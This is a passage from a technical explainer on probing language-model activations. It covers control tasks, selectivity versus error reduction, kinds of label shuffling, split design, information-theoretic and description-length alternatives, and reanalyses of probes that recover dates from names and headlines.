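Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, used a ratio instead. They fitted probes to predict the coordinates and populations of cities and countries from the activations of several language models, including GPT-2. For the control they permuted the targets at random, repeated this ten times and averaged the errors. Their probe error reduction is

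$$\text{PER} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for a probe that does no better on the real task than on the control, and negative for one that does worse. A linear probe on GPT-2 scored 0.364 for the coordinates of cities, so its average error in kilometres was 36% smaller than the control's. A linear probe for the populations of countries, trained on static Word2Vec embeddings, scored −0.242.

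An invented example shows how the two measures compare for years. The start years from 02 to 98 have a standard deviation of 28 years. Suppose the probe's root-mean-square error (RMSE) on the real task is 4 years. Its R² is then 1 − 4²/28², or 0.98. If the control has an R² of 0.67, its RMSE is 28 × √0.33, or about 16 years. The selectivity is 0.98 − 0.67 = 0.31, and the error reduction is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75.

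If the error on the real task doubles to 8 years, R² falls only to 0.92 and selectivity to 0.25, but the error reduction falls to 0.50. Selectivity differs little between good probes because the control's R² of 0.67 limits it to 0.33, even for a perfect probe. These selectivities shouldn't be compared with the 0.4 to 0.6 that Li and Subramani found for inflection, because the two tasks have different maximums.

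Error reduction depends on how error is measured. With squared errors instead of RMSE, the same invented probe would score 0.94. Liétard and colleagues measured errors in kilometres for coordinates and used squared errors for populations, so their scores for the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Reporting both R² values and the errors in years is safest, because readers can then calculate either measure.

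The researcher can also lower the control score by giving the probe fewer features. Hewitt and Liang restricted their probe to rank 10, but a probe that predicts one number already has rank 1. The researcher can instead reduce the head's output to its first ten principal components, the directions along which it varies most, and fit the probe to those. The expected control score is then at most 10/96, or about 0.10. If the real score stays near 0.98, ten features are enough to read off the years in order but far too few to memorize them. A large drop in the real score would be harder to interpret, because the year could lie along a direction in which the head's output varies little.

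### What each kind of shuffle tests

Researchers use "shuffled" for several different controls. Permuting the years by value, as above, gives all prompts with the start year 32 the same wrong label. This control measures how well the probe can memorize.

Shuffling the labels sentence by sentence breaks this link. One prompt about 1732 might get the label 71 and another the label 15. With no consistent label to memorize, the probe can at best predict the average year, and its R² on new sentences will be around zero. Even in training, with 8,000 prompts and 64 features, the expected R² is only 0.008. A probe on the imaginary head with no order would get an R² of 0.67, compared with around zero for this control.

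The sentence-by-sentence shuffle is still a useful check for errors. If a probe scores well on labels assigned this way, information has leaked between the training and test sets. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) used it with probes that predict whether answers to medical questions are correct. Performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averaged 0.488 with shuffled labels, compared with 0.710 to 0.770 with real labels. The paper concludes that the probe reads "the correctness signal, not spurious structure". But this control does not rule out every spurious cue. If some topic had mostly correct answers, the probe could learn to recognise the topic, and shuffling the labels would remove that cue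 along with the real signal.

These two controls are easy to confuse. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs" and leave out the requirement that inputs of the same type share a label. Anyone who followed that description literally for the year-span task would shuffle the labels sentence by sentence and get a control score near zero.

Another control shuffles the real labels only among examples that share some property, which tests whether this property explains the probe's score. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used both this control and one in the style of Hewitt and Liang. They had two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, write out their reasoning, and saved the activations at every token. They copied each saved activation into a run in which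 the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was correct and "failed" otherwise, and used a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone.

The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen over 25 tasks. However, activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could exploit this by estimating an activation's position in the text, without detecting whether the model is close to a solution.

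For their origin control, Mehrafarin and Konstas gave each position in the reasoning one fixed random label, the same for all questions. Position replaces word type here, and the probe can succeed only by identifying which position an activation came from. For their within-position control, they shuffled the real labels among all the activations at the same position. This preserves each position's true success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes, so the probe can use only the position's success rate.

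| Model | Real AUROC | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is the more informative one because it tests the specific shortcut that Mehrafarin and Konstas were worried about. Position alone gets the probes only slightly above 0.5, so most of their success comes from differences between activations at the same position. The origin control shows that the probes can also partly memorize arbitrary labels for positions. The probe for Qwen failed on a set of questions about causal judgement, where it reached only 0.524, slightly below its origin control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a related shuffle that swaps whole label sequences between inputs, and its controls also scored no better than position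 alone would allow.

Position does not cause this problem for a year probe at the last token, but the century can if start years differ between centuries. To test this, the researcher can shuffle the start years among prompts from the same century and fit the probe again. Any R² clearly above zero comes from differences between centuries. For the death years of historical figures, the same shuffle within each occupation would show how well a probe could score just by distinguishing occupations, such as kings from film directors.

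### Why the control depends on the split

Hewitt and Liang point out that accuracy on their control task has a ceiling. A probe that has memorized every training label can get right only the test items whose type also occurred in training, plus whatever it gets by chance on the others. With a random-sentence split, all 97 start years occur in training, so the ceiling is 100%. No test year occurs in training with a held-out-year split. Because the labels are random, knowing that 32 has the label 71 doesn't help the probe predict the label of 33, and control accuracy falls to chance however well the probe memorizes.

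The same thing happens when every name occurs only once. If Dante appears in a single prompt, that prompt is in either the training set or the test set, so memorizing Dante's label in training doesn't help the probe on the test set. The task of predicting whether two countries share a border, in Liétard and colleagues' study, seems to be an example. Control accuracies ranged from 0.49 to 0.52, as the researchers expected for random binary labels. The selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 in that task are therefore the real accuracies minus chance accuracy.

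In a regression, the control can fall far below chance. On a held-out-year split, the probe trains on 77 or 78 years. If the 64 features behaved like independent random numbers and there were no penalty, the expected R² of the control on new years would be between −5 and −6. The probe fits its random labels closely in training, but its predictions for the remaining years are far off. Subtracting such a number from the real R² gives a meaningless selectivity above 5.

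Milder versions of this have appeared in recent papers. *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, 2026) used ridge regression to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete people find them, from the activations of ten models, and tested the probes on held-out words. With permuted ratings, R² ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, and the paper subtracted these values from the R² with real ratings to get selectivity. A probe with an R² of zero on the real ratings could have a selectivity as high as 0.58.

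This hardly mattered for some of their conclusions. Giving the model a word in context instead of on its own raised the median selectivity by 0.112 and the raw R² by 0.106. But in bidirectional models, the last fifth of the layers contained 29.66% of the best layers by raw R² and only 7.41% by selectivity. Both counts use the same real scores, so the difference comes entirely from how badly the control probes did in different layers. Those probes had no memorized words to rely on, so the difference does not show that late layers make memorization easier.

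Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured selectivity with both kinds of split. They followed two small open models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, through training and fitted probes for 12 properties of text. For the seven classification tasks, such as parts of speech, the same words appeared in training and testing, so the control probe could memorize them. For the five regressions, such as the frequency of a word or word pair, they kept the test items out of training, and they explain in an appendix that memorizing cannot help the control there. They report selectivities above 1 for some of the regressions. R² cannot exceed 1, so the control's R² must have been negative in those cases. Selectivity therefore means "better than memorizing" in the classification tasks and roughly "better than noise" in the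 regressions.

A held-out-year split needs no control for memorized years, because memorizing the training years doesn't help the probe predict the held-out ones. The natural baseline is R² = 0, the score for always guessing the average. Permutations are still useful as a significance test. The researcher shuffles the 97 years and reruns the whole held-out-year procedure, perhaps 1,000 times. If none of the shuffled orders reaches the real R², luck is a very unlikely explanation for it. This test doesn't show where the order came from. The embedding of the token 32 may already place it between 31 and 33, and to test that, the researcher needs to compare the probe on the head with the same probe on the embedding.

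For names, the researcher can also restore the memorization control by writing several sentences about each person and splitting the sentences at random between the training and test sets. The expected score for permuted years is then at most the number of features divided by one less than the number of names, or about 0.41 with 10,000 names and the 4,096 entries of the residual stream in OLMo2-7B. Holding out whole names better tests what the model has learned about people in general, but a baseline that guesses the average year is then too easy to beat, because a name alone can suggest a period. The comparison needs a baseline that can also use such hints.

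| Data and split | Expected R² of the control | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Start years shared between training and test | At most 0.67 for one head | Selectivity or error reduction |
| Start years held out | Zero or below | Guessing the average, permutation test, the same probe on embeddings |
| Each name in several sentences, split at random | At most features ÷ (names − 1) | Selectivity or error reduction |
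| Each name used once, or names held out | Zero or below | Permutation test, baselines that use the words in the name |

### Common mistakes

A single permutation is not enough to estimate the control R² reliably. For the idealised head, the control R² varies between permutations with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, so most permutations score between 0.53 and 0.80. In the invented example, the selectivity could come out as 0.18 or 0.45 depending on the shuffle. Averaging ten permutations reduces the standard deviation to about 0.02. The extra permutations take very little compute, because the activations stay the same and only the small regression has to run again.

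Choosing a separate penalty for the control is a subtler error. If the researcher selects penalties by performance on held-out years, the best penalty for random labels is the largest available, since it makes the probe predict the average every time. The control's R² then drops to about zero, and the selectivity in the invented example rises from 0.31 to 0.98. The head has not changed, and the real probe, with its weaker penalty, could still have memorized the years. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this by giving each control probe the penalty chosen for the corresponding real probe.

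The control labels must also have the same distribution as the real ones. Suppose someone draws the control labels from the full years between 1102 and 1798 but leaves the real labels as two-digit numbers. The standard deviation of the control labels rises from 28 to about 200 years. R² adjusts for this, but the control's RMSE grows to more than 110 years, and the error reduction rises from 0.75 to 0.97. The problem is worse with death years. Lists of historical figures contain many more people from recent centuries than from antiquity, so drawing random years evenly from the whole range would make the control labels much more spread out than the real ones. Shuffling the actual death years among the names avoids this.

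## Disputes over control tasks and the alternatives

Researchers disagree about whether a probing study needs a control task. Some treat it as basic good practice. Others prefer to measure information in bits or how much data the probe needs, and some argue that a careful train-test split makes the control pointless. Whether a year probe needs a control task depends mostly on whether the same start years occur in both training and testing.

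### How much high selectivity proves

Barez and colleagues put control-task baselines first in their list of standards for probing research. The case for this is strong, because we can't tell from a score alone how much of it the probe could have achieved by memorizing.

They also make the bolder claim that high selectivity indicates that "the probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the target property". But they warn in the same chapter that a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with parts of speech. Such a shortcut raises the real score but not the control score, so the probe looks more selective.

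Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 names, each in several sentences. Half belong to kings, whose death years average 1500 with a standard deviation of 100 years, and half to film directors, whose death years average 1980 with a standard deviation of 20. An activation contains one number that separates kings from directors and nothing else about when anyone died. A probe on that number explains 92% of the variance in death years, but only about 0.01% if we shuffle the years among the names. Its selectivity is therefore 0.92, although it can't distinguish one king's death year from another's. Shuffling the years within each occupation would show that the probe relies on occupation, because it would still explain 92% of the variance. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran a check of this kind for position in the text, and all 50 probes in their main analysis still beat the control.

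Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every training checkpoint of both Pythia models for two grammatical properties, dependency length and dependency depth. They explain that these properties depend more on the sentence than on the word, so a probe memorizes one random label per word more easily than it learns the true values. Yet selectivity for both rose steadily during training, so the models were probably learning something relevant.

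For many of the other properties, the control made little difference, and the selectivity curve was nearly the raw-score curve shifted up or down. Using raw scores instead of selectivity to analyze when properties become decodable changed the counts of what came first by only one property out of 12 in each model.

### The objection from information theory

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject the question that control tasks are meant to answer. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing an activation reduces uncertainty about a property. If all 97 start years are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 97, or about 6.6 bits, and no activation can provide more information about the year than that.

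Pimentel and colleagues start from the data-processing inequality, the theorem behind Alain and Bengio's point that a network cannot add information about its input. They then assume that different sentences always produce different activations, which is plausible because two long vectors of real numbers will almost never coincide exactly. On this assumption, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the model hasn't lost any information either. We therefore know before training any probe that the activations and the sentence are equally informative.

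A probe's predictions give only a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They consider the distinction between a representation that encodes the structure and a probe that has learned the task a false dichotomy.

This argument is too broad to distinguish between GPT-2's heads. The softmax function that produces attention weights never outputs exactly zero, so every head at the last position receives at least a trace of the 32. With unlimited numerical precision, each head's output would almost certainly be different for every prompt. All 144 heads would then provide the full 6.6 bits, including head 7.8, whose outputs show no order by year. A head that passed on 97 arbitrary tags would also provide the full 6.6 bits.

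Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about the representations. They also accept that a model may make information easier to extract. They don't define ease of extraction, but they recommend that future work do so.

A year probe should measure how easily the year can be extracted. GPT-2's later layers can't reverse the whole computation to recover the prompt. They have only a limited number of matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions to turn the start year into a prediction. An MLP begins with a linear map, so it can at least access information that a linear probe can read.

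In place of a control task, Pimentel and colleagues propose a control function, which leaves the labels alone and changes the activation. It replaces each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, such as a static word embedding or a one-hot code (a list with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else). The gain is the additional information in the original activation:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

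Here $T$ is the property, $R$ the activation and $c$ the control function. $I$ is mutual information, and $H$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the vector after the bar.

They used this to test a multilingual version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, on parts of speech in eleven languages. In English, the initial uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A static embedding from fastText reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT's activation reduced it to 0.23, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the languages, by less than 9% each time. Its largest gain, about 12%, was on grammatical relations between words in English.

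The estimated gain for parts of speech was negative in the other six languages, although the data-processing inequality means the true gain cannot be. In Turkish, for example, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best one, but even that fell short of a perfect probe. So in practice, their estimates also depend on how easily a probe can learn from the activations.

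A control function is of little use in the year-span task because a one-hot code for the token 32 already fully determines the start year, so no head can have a positive gain over it. The method is more useful when the answer depends on context.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks directly. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so choosing probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorising, since people also learn words that way.

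The objection that "love" can be a noun or a verb is fair for parts of speech, but it doesn't apply to start years, because the token 32 has the same label in every prompt of the real task, as it does in the control task. The defence of memorization is weaker, because it matters whether the model or the probe memorized the labels. We want to find out, among other things, whether GPT-2 memorized facts about years in training, and a table that the probe memorized from its own training set is not evidence about GPT-2.

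### Are the two controls equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile the two approaches. They start from an identity that Pimentel and colleagues use as well:

$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}$$

The loss is the average number of bits the probe needs per label. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible predictions given the activation. Zhu and Rudzicz take the identity as support for Hewitt and Liang, because a low loss could come from either an informative activation or a probe that has learned the task.

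But the KL term is never negative, so if an activation contains no information about the start year, the loss is at least 6.6 bits however good the probe is. A low loss therefore requires both an informative activation and a good probe. The identity does support the weaker claim that when one activation gives a lower loss than another, the difference may be due to the information or to how well the probe fits.

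Zhu and Rudzicz then derive that selectivity, measured in bits, has the same error as Pimentel and colleagues' gain, apart from constants. The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. This holds if the researcher shuffles labels sentence by sentence. The proof doesn't cover Hewitt and Liang's control, in which every word type keeps its label, because an activation that identifies the word then also identifies the label. For example, if start year 32 always has the shuffled label 71, an activation has exactly as much information about the shuffled label as about the real one.

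Zhu and Rudzicz scored over 10,000 probe settings for parts of speech in English, French and Spanish. They report that the two criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14. They defend these figures by pointing out that the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.18. Even so, correlations this low give little reason to expect the two criteria to select the same probe.

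### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message. In the version they call online coding, Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and then follow these steps:

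1. Alice sends the labels of a small first block without any prediction. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/97 costs 6.6.
4. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

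With $B$ blocks, of which the first contains $n$ labels, the total length is

$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{B} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{block } b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(j)}$$

where $q_b(j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the blocks before block $b$ gives to the correct label of example $j$. A probe that needs many examples to become accurate pays for it in the early blocks.

An invented case with 1,000 year-span prompts shows how this works. Suppose the probe reads the whole residual stream, which has enough entries to fit the 97 start years in any order. In the end it predicts the shuffled years as well as the real ones, but it takes longer to learn them:

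| Prompts | Bits per label, real years | Bits per label, shuffled years |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 101–200 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 201–400 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 401–1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total bits | 1,860 | 2,720 |

Guessing uniformly on every block would take 6,600 bits. The probe scores the same on the last block with real and shuffled years, but the shuffled years take 860 more bits in total. The probe learns the real years sooner because it can infer an unseen 33 from 32 and 34.

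This works only if the probe predicts a number and spreads its probability over nearby years, for example with a bell curve. If it treats the years as 97 unrelated classes, shuffling only renames them, and both codes should be equally long. Dataset size also matters. In a set of 10,000 prompts, the first 625 already contain nearly all 97 start years, so for a probe on the residual stream, most of the difference would appear in those early blocks.

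Voita and Titov tested their method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control. On the bottom layer, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the random labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones only 173. Ambiguity probably explains the higher control accuracy. The probe can't tell from a fixed vector for "love" whether the word is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but it can look up the word's random label, which never changes.

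Code length was also more stable than accuracy. In all ten probe settings for this layer, the real labels had a shorter code than the random ones, but in eight of them the random labels had higher accuracy. The ranking of ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy changed with the random seed, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

Description length still needs a control. On the bottom layer, random labels compressed by a factor of almost 17 relative to uniform guessing, compared with 29.5 for the real labels. Without that comparison, a factor of 17 might look like good evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech. For a year probe, it is therefore sensible to compute the code length for both the real years and shuffled ones.

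Voita and Titov also describe a variational code, which counts the probe's weights directly in the code length. Its results agreed with those of online coding, but it requires a prior distribution over the weights. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls this choice of prior "seemingly arbitrary" and proposes a class of codes to address the problem. Online coding is easier for a year probe, because the researcher only has to train an ordinary probe several times on growing amounts of data.

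### Control accuracy depends on the model too

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that, for GPT-2 small, the probe is not the only possible source of success on a control task's random labels. The contrary assumption is common. For example, *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, attributes above-chance control accuracy to "probe capacity rather than property-presence in the representation".

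One study compared two ordinary probes with a method that uses GPT-2 itself as the probe. This method keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and places up to 200 learned vectors before the text, trained so that GPT-2 outputs the right label as its next token. The study tested each method on part-of-speech tagging and on a control task that assigns each word a random tag, then repeated the tests on a GPT-2 with randomly reset weights.

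| Method | Real task, trained | Control, trained | Real task, random weights | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained model, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.80 points, which suggested that it learned the most by itself. But on the model with random weights, prompting did little better than always giving the most common tag, while the other two probes learned a good deal by themselves. Li, Cotterell and Sachan attributed the contradiction to the control task. Every method's accuracy on it dropped when they randomized the weights, so that accuracy must depend on the activations as well as on the probe.

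The drop for prompting, from 74.48% to 7.66%, is the largest but the least relevant to a year probe, because the learned vectors act through GPT-2's own layers, and random layers may be impossible to steer. The linear probe reads activations without changing them, and its control accuracy fell by only 13 points. This smaller drop still shows that some activations make words easier to memorize than others, as Hewitt and Liang had suggested when they compared ELMo's layers.

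There is good reason not to rank heads or models by selectivity alone. If a GPT-2 head mixes the start year with a lot of information about the noun, both the real and the shuffled years may be harder for a probe to learn. The control score would then be low because of the head, even though the probe could memorize just as well.

The control is still worth keeping. A researcher who compares real and shuffled years on one head uses the same activations for both, so a head that is easy to memorize raises both scores. *Probing via Prompting* reports results that show why the control is useful. On the model with random weights, the linear probe's real accuracy is 38.84%, far above the 12.58% for always guessing the most common tag. Without the control, that might look like evidence of grammar, but the control accuracy of 35.76% shows that the probe could score nearly as high by memorizing words.

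### Is a linear probe too simple to need a control?

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, make a careful case for leaving out control tasks. They studied how language models count letters, such as the p's in "apple". For each letter, they trained a linear classifier to predict the count from the activations. They put each word in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so memorizing the training words was no help on the test words. They also argue that a single linear layer has the least possible capacity for memorizing.

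The argument from the split is right, as it is for held-out years, but the probe can still use patterns that different words share. When a word consists of several tokens, the probe reads the activation at the last one, and many words have the same ending. It could learn that a word ending in "-tion" has at least one i without any information about the rest of the word. Unlike a control task, a baseline given only a word's ending and length would show how much of the probe's accuracy such patterns could explain.

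The argument from simplicity is much weaker. A linear probe on one GPT-2 head has 65 parameters (64 weights and a constant). Although 10,000 prompts provide about 154 examples per parameter, they contain only 97 different start years, or about 1.5 per parameter. This is why a probe can reach an R² of 0.67 on shuffled years when the same years appear in training and testing.

A linear classifier with one class per year can memorize even more easily. Suppose a head outputs a fixed vector for each start year, and these vectors have the same length but different directions. If the probe uses each year's vector as the weights for that year's class, the right class always gets the highest score, because a vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any other vector of the same length. The classifier is 100% accurate even if the directions are arbitrary. Two numbers per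 vector would be enough, and a head outputs 64.

Testing a probe on held-out years can make a control task unnecessary, but using a linear probe is not enough to do so. With few distinct years to train on, a probe without a strong enough penalty may fail on new years even though the head orders them perfectly. A control task won't reveal that mistake. It is better to refit the probe with a stronger penalty or fewer features, and to choose between the versions using only the training years.

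## Years attached to names and texts: how much comes from word associations

A probe can predict roughly when a person died from hints in their name, even if the model has stored nothing about that person. Most people would guess that a man called Æthelwulf died in the Middle Ages and that a man called Gaius was a Roman, even if they had never heard of either, and a probe can use the same hints. So if a probe recovers Dante Alighieri's death year, 1321, from the activations on a prompt that contains only his name, this may not show that the model has stored the date, even though the year isn't in the prompt. Memorization by the probe is a minor worry if, as in the earlier example, each name occurs in only one prompt.

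Researchers can use four baselines to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy comes from word associations. They can fit the same probe to the model's token embeddings before any layer has processed them, to static word embeddings from a much simpler system, or to a copy of the model with random weights. They can also calculate how accurate a guess based only on the century would be.

### Probes for three kinds of dates

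Most of this debate is about Gurnee and Tegmark's data and results. Their data covers 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, with at most the 350 most famous from each decade. They judged fame by identification numbers in the database Wikidata, a measure they admit is imperfect. The data also includes 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, each with its creator's name, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They kept all works by one creator on the same side of the train-test split, because otherwise the probe could date a song from the singer's other songs.

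They ran each name or headline through the Llama-2 models, saved the residual stream at its last token, and fitted a ridge regression for every layer. R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. At 60% of the depth, the scores on test items were:

| Model | Probe | Death years | Art and entertainment | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
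| | MLP | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| | MLP | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| | MLP | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe never scored more than 0.014 above the linear one, and on the smallest model it scored nearly 0.1 lower for headlines. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, or at least that time is linearly decodable, but the table supports only the weaker claim.

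Asking the model for the date before giving the name made little or no difference to the probe's scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them by a surprising amount. An average of static word vectors for the name would be the same with or without the random tokens, so the activations depend on more than the words of the name. This doesn't tell us where the date information comes from, though. The headline results are the easiest to explain without assuming the model has an internal timeline. For example, the words "socially distanced" are enough to date the headline "Pilgrims, Fewer and Socially Distanced, Arrive in Mecca for Annual Hajj" to the pandemic.

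### Could the probe have built the timeline?

The most important objection to Gurnee and Tegmark's results, which they raise themselves, is that the probe could have built the timeline itself from unordered markers, like the century markers described earlier. They give the example of a model with an on-off feature for each country. A latitude probe could weight each country's feature by that country's latitude. It would then place every city at the centre of its country and get a high R², although the model represents only which country a city is in.

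For dates, the markers needn't be centuries. They could be features for popes, Tang dynasty poets and film directors.

Gurnee and Tegmark's main test was to hold out whole blocks of data and measure the proximity error, which is 0.5 for random guesses and lower for better predictions. For places in Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when they held out the whole country a place was in. For death years, as described earlier, holding out whole centuries made almost no difference. The results for the other dates were in between. In Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.105 to 0.122 for works from a held-out decade and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines from a held-out year. Gurnee and Tegmark call their block tests weak evidence that the probes pick up features the model has learned, but think the probes still memorize how to convert those features into human coordinates.

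They also left out one type of item at a time. If the model kept separate timelines for books and songs, a probe trained only on songs should fail on books. In Llama-2-70B, the error for historical figures stayed at 0.149, but for art and entertainment it rose from 0.159 to 0.271. The rank correlation remained high, so the probe put the works mostly in the right order but was off by a constant, probably because books and songs in the dataset come from different periods.

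In a third check, they reduced the activations to a few principal components, which left the probe with far fewer weights than the usual 4,096 to 8,192. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They conclude that the order of events explains enough of the variation to appear in the top dozen or so components, while converting that order to calendar years takes more components. This is good evidence that the probe didn't need thousands of weights to find an order, but it doesn't show that the order goes beyond word associations, because static word embeddings have the same property.

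### What a guess from the century explains

In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Barenholtz reanalysed the same historical figures. He calculated that differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variance in death years, so knowing only the century of each death would be enough for an R² that rounds to 1.00. These numbers come from the revised version of October 2026, which omits the 272 cities in an earlier version.

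If four people died in 1410, 1490, 1810 and 1890, a guesser who knows only the century of each death and answers with that century's average would say 1450, 1450, 1850 and 1850. Every answer is 40 years off, so the squared errors add up to 6,400. The squared distances of the true years from their overall average, 1650, add up to 166,400. R² is therefore 1 − 6,400/166,400, or about 0.96.

The real dataset covers a much longer period, so R² is even higher. Its death years have a standard deviation of roughly 450 years. If deaths are spread evenly over a century, their variance around its midpoint is 100²/12, or about 833, so

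$$R^2 \approx 1 - \frac{833}{450^2} \approx 0.996$$

Yet the guesser cannot tell who died first within a century. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracts each century's average from both the true years and the predictions, then correlates what is left. In the example, the true years become −40, 40, −40 and 40, and all four guesses become 0. The correlation is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the spread of the guesses, which is zero. With a little random scatter added to the guesses, the correlation would be zero on average.

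Order within a century hardly affects R². A probe that placed everyone in the right century but reversed the order inside each one would still explain about 98% of the variance in the real data. But the century guess isn't a realistic comparison, because it starts from the correct century, which a probe has to work out. The probe on Llama-2-7B has an R² of 0.78, well below that of the century guess.

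### Static embeddings of names

For a fairer comparison, Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and fitted a linear probe to predict death years from the averages, using the original study's split of training and test names. R² was 0.42 with Word2Vec, 0.50 with GloVe and 0.57 with fastText, three standard collections of word vectors. A linear probe can therefore explain about half the variance in death years using word vectors that don't depend on context.

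Token embeddings gave similar results. In Llama-2-7B, the embedding of the last token alone, which may be just a piece of a surname, reached 0.31, and the average over all tokens of the name reached 0.52. The best layer reached 0.78, so Llama-2's layers add something that averaging the token embeddings cannot.

Barenholtz argues that Llama-2 improves on GloVe mostly in choosing a person's century. The median error fell from 175 years with GloVe to 95 with Llama-2, but no representation ordered people well within centuries, where the highest correlation was 0.12. He sees choosing the century as coarse sorting, which richer word associations should also be able to improve.

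The low correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look. Suppose a probe reads a real, continuous timeline but makes random errors, and its predictions follow the true year equally closely within centuries and across them. Since only 0.4% of the variance lies within centuries, its within-century correlation should be

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{0.004\,R^2}{0.004\,R^2 + 1 - R^2}}$$

Putting in the R² of each probe gives almost exactly the correlations that Barenholtz measured:

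| Representation | R² | Within-century r of a noisy timeline | Measured r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of last token | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, average token embedding | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

With errors this large, even a real timeline would barely order people within a century. A probe would need an R² of about 0.99 to reach a within-century correlation of 0.5. The measured correlations are therefore compatible with both an imprecise timeline and century labels. They are not evidence for the timeline over the labels, because the static vectors fit the same formula.

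The same applies to another of Barenholtz's results. When he replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for everyone from the same century, R² rose from 0.78 to 0.94. Averaging removes random errors, so predictions from a noisy timeline would improve by about as much.

### Vectors for people instead of words

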